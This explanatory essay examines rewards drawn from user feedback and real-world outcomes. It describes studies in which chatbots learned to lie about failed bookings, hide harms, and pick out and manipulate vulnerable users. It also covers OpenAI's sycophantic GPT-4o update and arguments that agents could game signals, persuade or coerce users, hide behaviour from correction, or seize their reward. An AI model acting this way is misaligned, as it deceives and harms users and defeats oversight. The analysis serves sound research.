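In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of users simulated by language models. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, then trained on the conversations they rated highest and lowest. The team used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which trains on separate good and bad examples and can therefore use ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

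In one task, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot would claim the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or question whether the trip was a good idea. The false claim works only until the user finds out there is no booking, and a later rating would probably reflect that. But a user who was talked out of the trip no longer expects a booking, so a later rating could remain high.

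In another task, simulated users could act before giving some of their ratings. They were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who did had a pleasant experience that could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and many more users went ahead. The later ratings reflected a simulated consequence of the users' actions, but only the early, pleasant part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic if applied to all users.

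They therefore also tested what happens when few users reward bad advice. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible.

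This kind of targeting can be hard to see in an average. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 40% to 90% among 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. Overall approval rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small, harmless improvement. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language also changed little or not at all in many of the trained models.

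Williams and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour by using GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations it classified as harmful. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed. They also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy task.

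The researchers attribute the manipulation to imperfect feedback rather than their training method, and a different method gave similar results in preliminary runs. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But every user was simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, but they can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour.

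### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

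OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. None of its checks before release specifically measured sycophancy.

If those users liked the update because it agreed with them, the test measured their approval correctly. The experts' impressions were less systematic, but they revealed a problem the approval figures did not show. Judging the behaviour itself was more useful here than measuring a real outcome, because the outcome was whether people liked the model.

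The case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report the separate effects of the update's several changes, which included changes to how the model used memory and newer data.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But the company would still be asking the same users, so waiting helps only if they discover in the meantime that the advice was bad.

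### Citations as a reward

Citations come from other researchers, so an author can't raise them just by pleasing the person who asked for the work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict which papers would be cited more and then used it to reward research ideas.

The judge's training data came from 2.1 million papers, paired by subfield and similar date. The citation gap in each pair had to be at least eight citations and at least 30% of the more-cited paper's count, which left 720,341 pairs. The judge took both titles and abstracts as input, generated reasoning about them, and received a reward of 1 for picking the more-cited paper.

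The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after those in its training data. So this judge predicts its delayed outcome fairly well, at least when the difference in citations is large.

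It is harder to determine what earns the citations. The judge's gains persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member, or papers on closely matched topics, so the judge doesn't rely only on famous names or fashionable subjects. It also picked the paper with better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs and the one with more online attention in 86.3%. Either good research or an appealing abstract could lead to more citations, better reviews and more attention. Comparing different abstracts for the same research would help separate Q from B, but the controls don't do this.

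The paper defines potential impact as the total number of citations an article can expect over time, so a citation gained through a persuasive abstract counts as much as one from a researcher who used the method.

To train the policy, Tong and colleagues gave it the title and abstract of a recent paper and had it propose several follow-up ideas. A smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, compared every pair of ideas. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, and GRPO did the rest. The researchers then had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro choose between the trained policy's ideas and those of the original 30-billion-parameter model, and took the majority vote. The trained policy won the following shares:

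| Judge used for the reward | Papers from January to July 2025 | Papers from August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same model, not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Training the judge on citations helped, but the untrained judge already achieved most of the improvement over 50%. In the first column, the untrained judge scored 23 points above 50%, and the trained judge scored 31.5 points above it. A general-purpose model could already reward much of what the three evaluators preferred.

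Using three other models guards against ideas that score well only with the judge used in training. It doesn't guard against preferences that language models share, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. The judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, but a policy can write an equally promising abstract for a method that would fail. In the study by Si and colleagues, AI-written ideas had a clear lead before anyone tried them and lost it afterwards. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that the new ideas would work or attract citations.

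A related approach uses journal decisions. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes training evaluators on where past research appeared and how prestigious the outlet was. Editors and reviewers usually decide before other researchers have tried to build on the work, so publication is closer to a forecast than citations are.

### Rewards grounded in consequences

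The argument for using outcomes despite these problems is that human forecasts limit what an AI can learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) use the term "human prejudgment" for feedback based on experts' foresight. They argue that an agent trained on this feedback can't discover strategies the experts undervalue. They want rewards from the environment instead, such as exam results for a language tutor or the measured strength of a new material.

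People can supply these grounded rewards too. Silver and Sutton expect, for example, that a user's report of whether a cake was tasty will be more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe. This is convincing for a cake, because the eater's pleasure is a large part of the goal. A head teacher's satisfaction with an attendance plan is different, because the plan is supposed to help pupils.

Possible reward signals include energy use and error rates, but also sales, visits and likes. All are consequences of what an agent does, but presentation can influence some far more than others. Grounding the reward in such outcomes removes the expert's prejudgment from it, but does not ensure that the signal is hard to influence by persuasion.

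Silver and Sutton recognise that no single signal will suit every user. They propose a reward function, possibly a neural network, that selects and combines signals to fit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback then adjusts the combination. Writing the signals as s₁, s₂ and so on, the agent maximizes

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

and the system chooses the weights w that lead to the best user feedback. A small amount of feedback can therefore guide a large amount of training on measurements.

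This gives some protection against persuasion. While the weights stay fixed on a count of pupils, the agent gets no extra reward for impressing the head teacher. But the feedback can also shift the weights to a worse signal. Suppose 50% of head teachers are satisfied when the agent trains on the pupil count and 60% when it trains on plan renewals, because training on renewals teaches it to write more persuasively. The system will then put its weight on renewals. Silver and Sutton note that one could view user feedback as the agent's overall objective, with the other signals serving it.

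### Objections and replies

Critics in AI safety research object that an agent can manipulate both the signals and the feedback. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. If every signal has a loophole like this, choosing cleverly among a hundred of them doesn't help. If the user's feedback determines which signal is chosen, the agent can gain by manipulating or coercing the user.

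Silver and Sutton's partial answer is that people can correct a bad reward as they notice its effects. In their example, people would change the reward of an agent told to make paperclips at the first signs of human concern, long before it used up the world's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games those goals, and they concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The critics agree that such correction works today, but they expect it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide whatever would prompt it.

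Other researchers find the critics' examples too crude, since a user would complain about forced exercise and the feedback would stop it. They think an agent is more likely to learn to do what people think is good. For example, it might present a convincing safety proposal that it doesn't expect to work. Persuasion is harder to correct than coercion because a persuaded user sees nothing to complain about.

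One suggested remedy is to withhold the reward until people are sure they won't regret giving it. Suppose an agent receives $100,000 to invest. Its owner gives the reward only after withdrawing $1 billion from the account and spending a year checking for lawbreaking and other tricks. The bank balance doesn't depend on how well the agent describes its strategy. For this to work, the agent must be able to learn from very rare rewards, and the proposal's proponents expect it to fail once the agent can seize control of the reward.

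They also doubt it would work for AI safety research, which has no measurable outcome like the bank balance. People would have to reward the arguments that convince them, and experts have disagreed for years, so some of them must have found wrong arguments convincing. Opponents of this view think checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, even in research.

Sceptics add that human checks are slow and would remove much of the benefit of automation. The reply is that people need to check only the final result, just as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This works for umbrellas because the label's claims don't affect whether rain gets through. An attendance plan can be checked the same way if somebody counts the pupils, but not if the district only asks the head teacher how it went.

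Researchers also disagree about whether commercial pressure will solve the problem. Some expect it to, because a model that writes impressive code or papers that don't work is of little use, so developers will have to fix the rewards before they can build much more capable systems. But if customers never realise that the work is bad, the developer can go on selling it.
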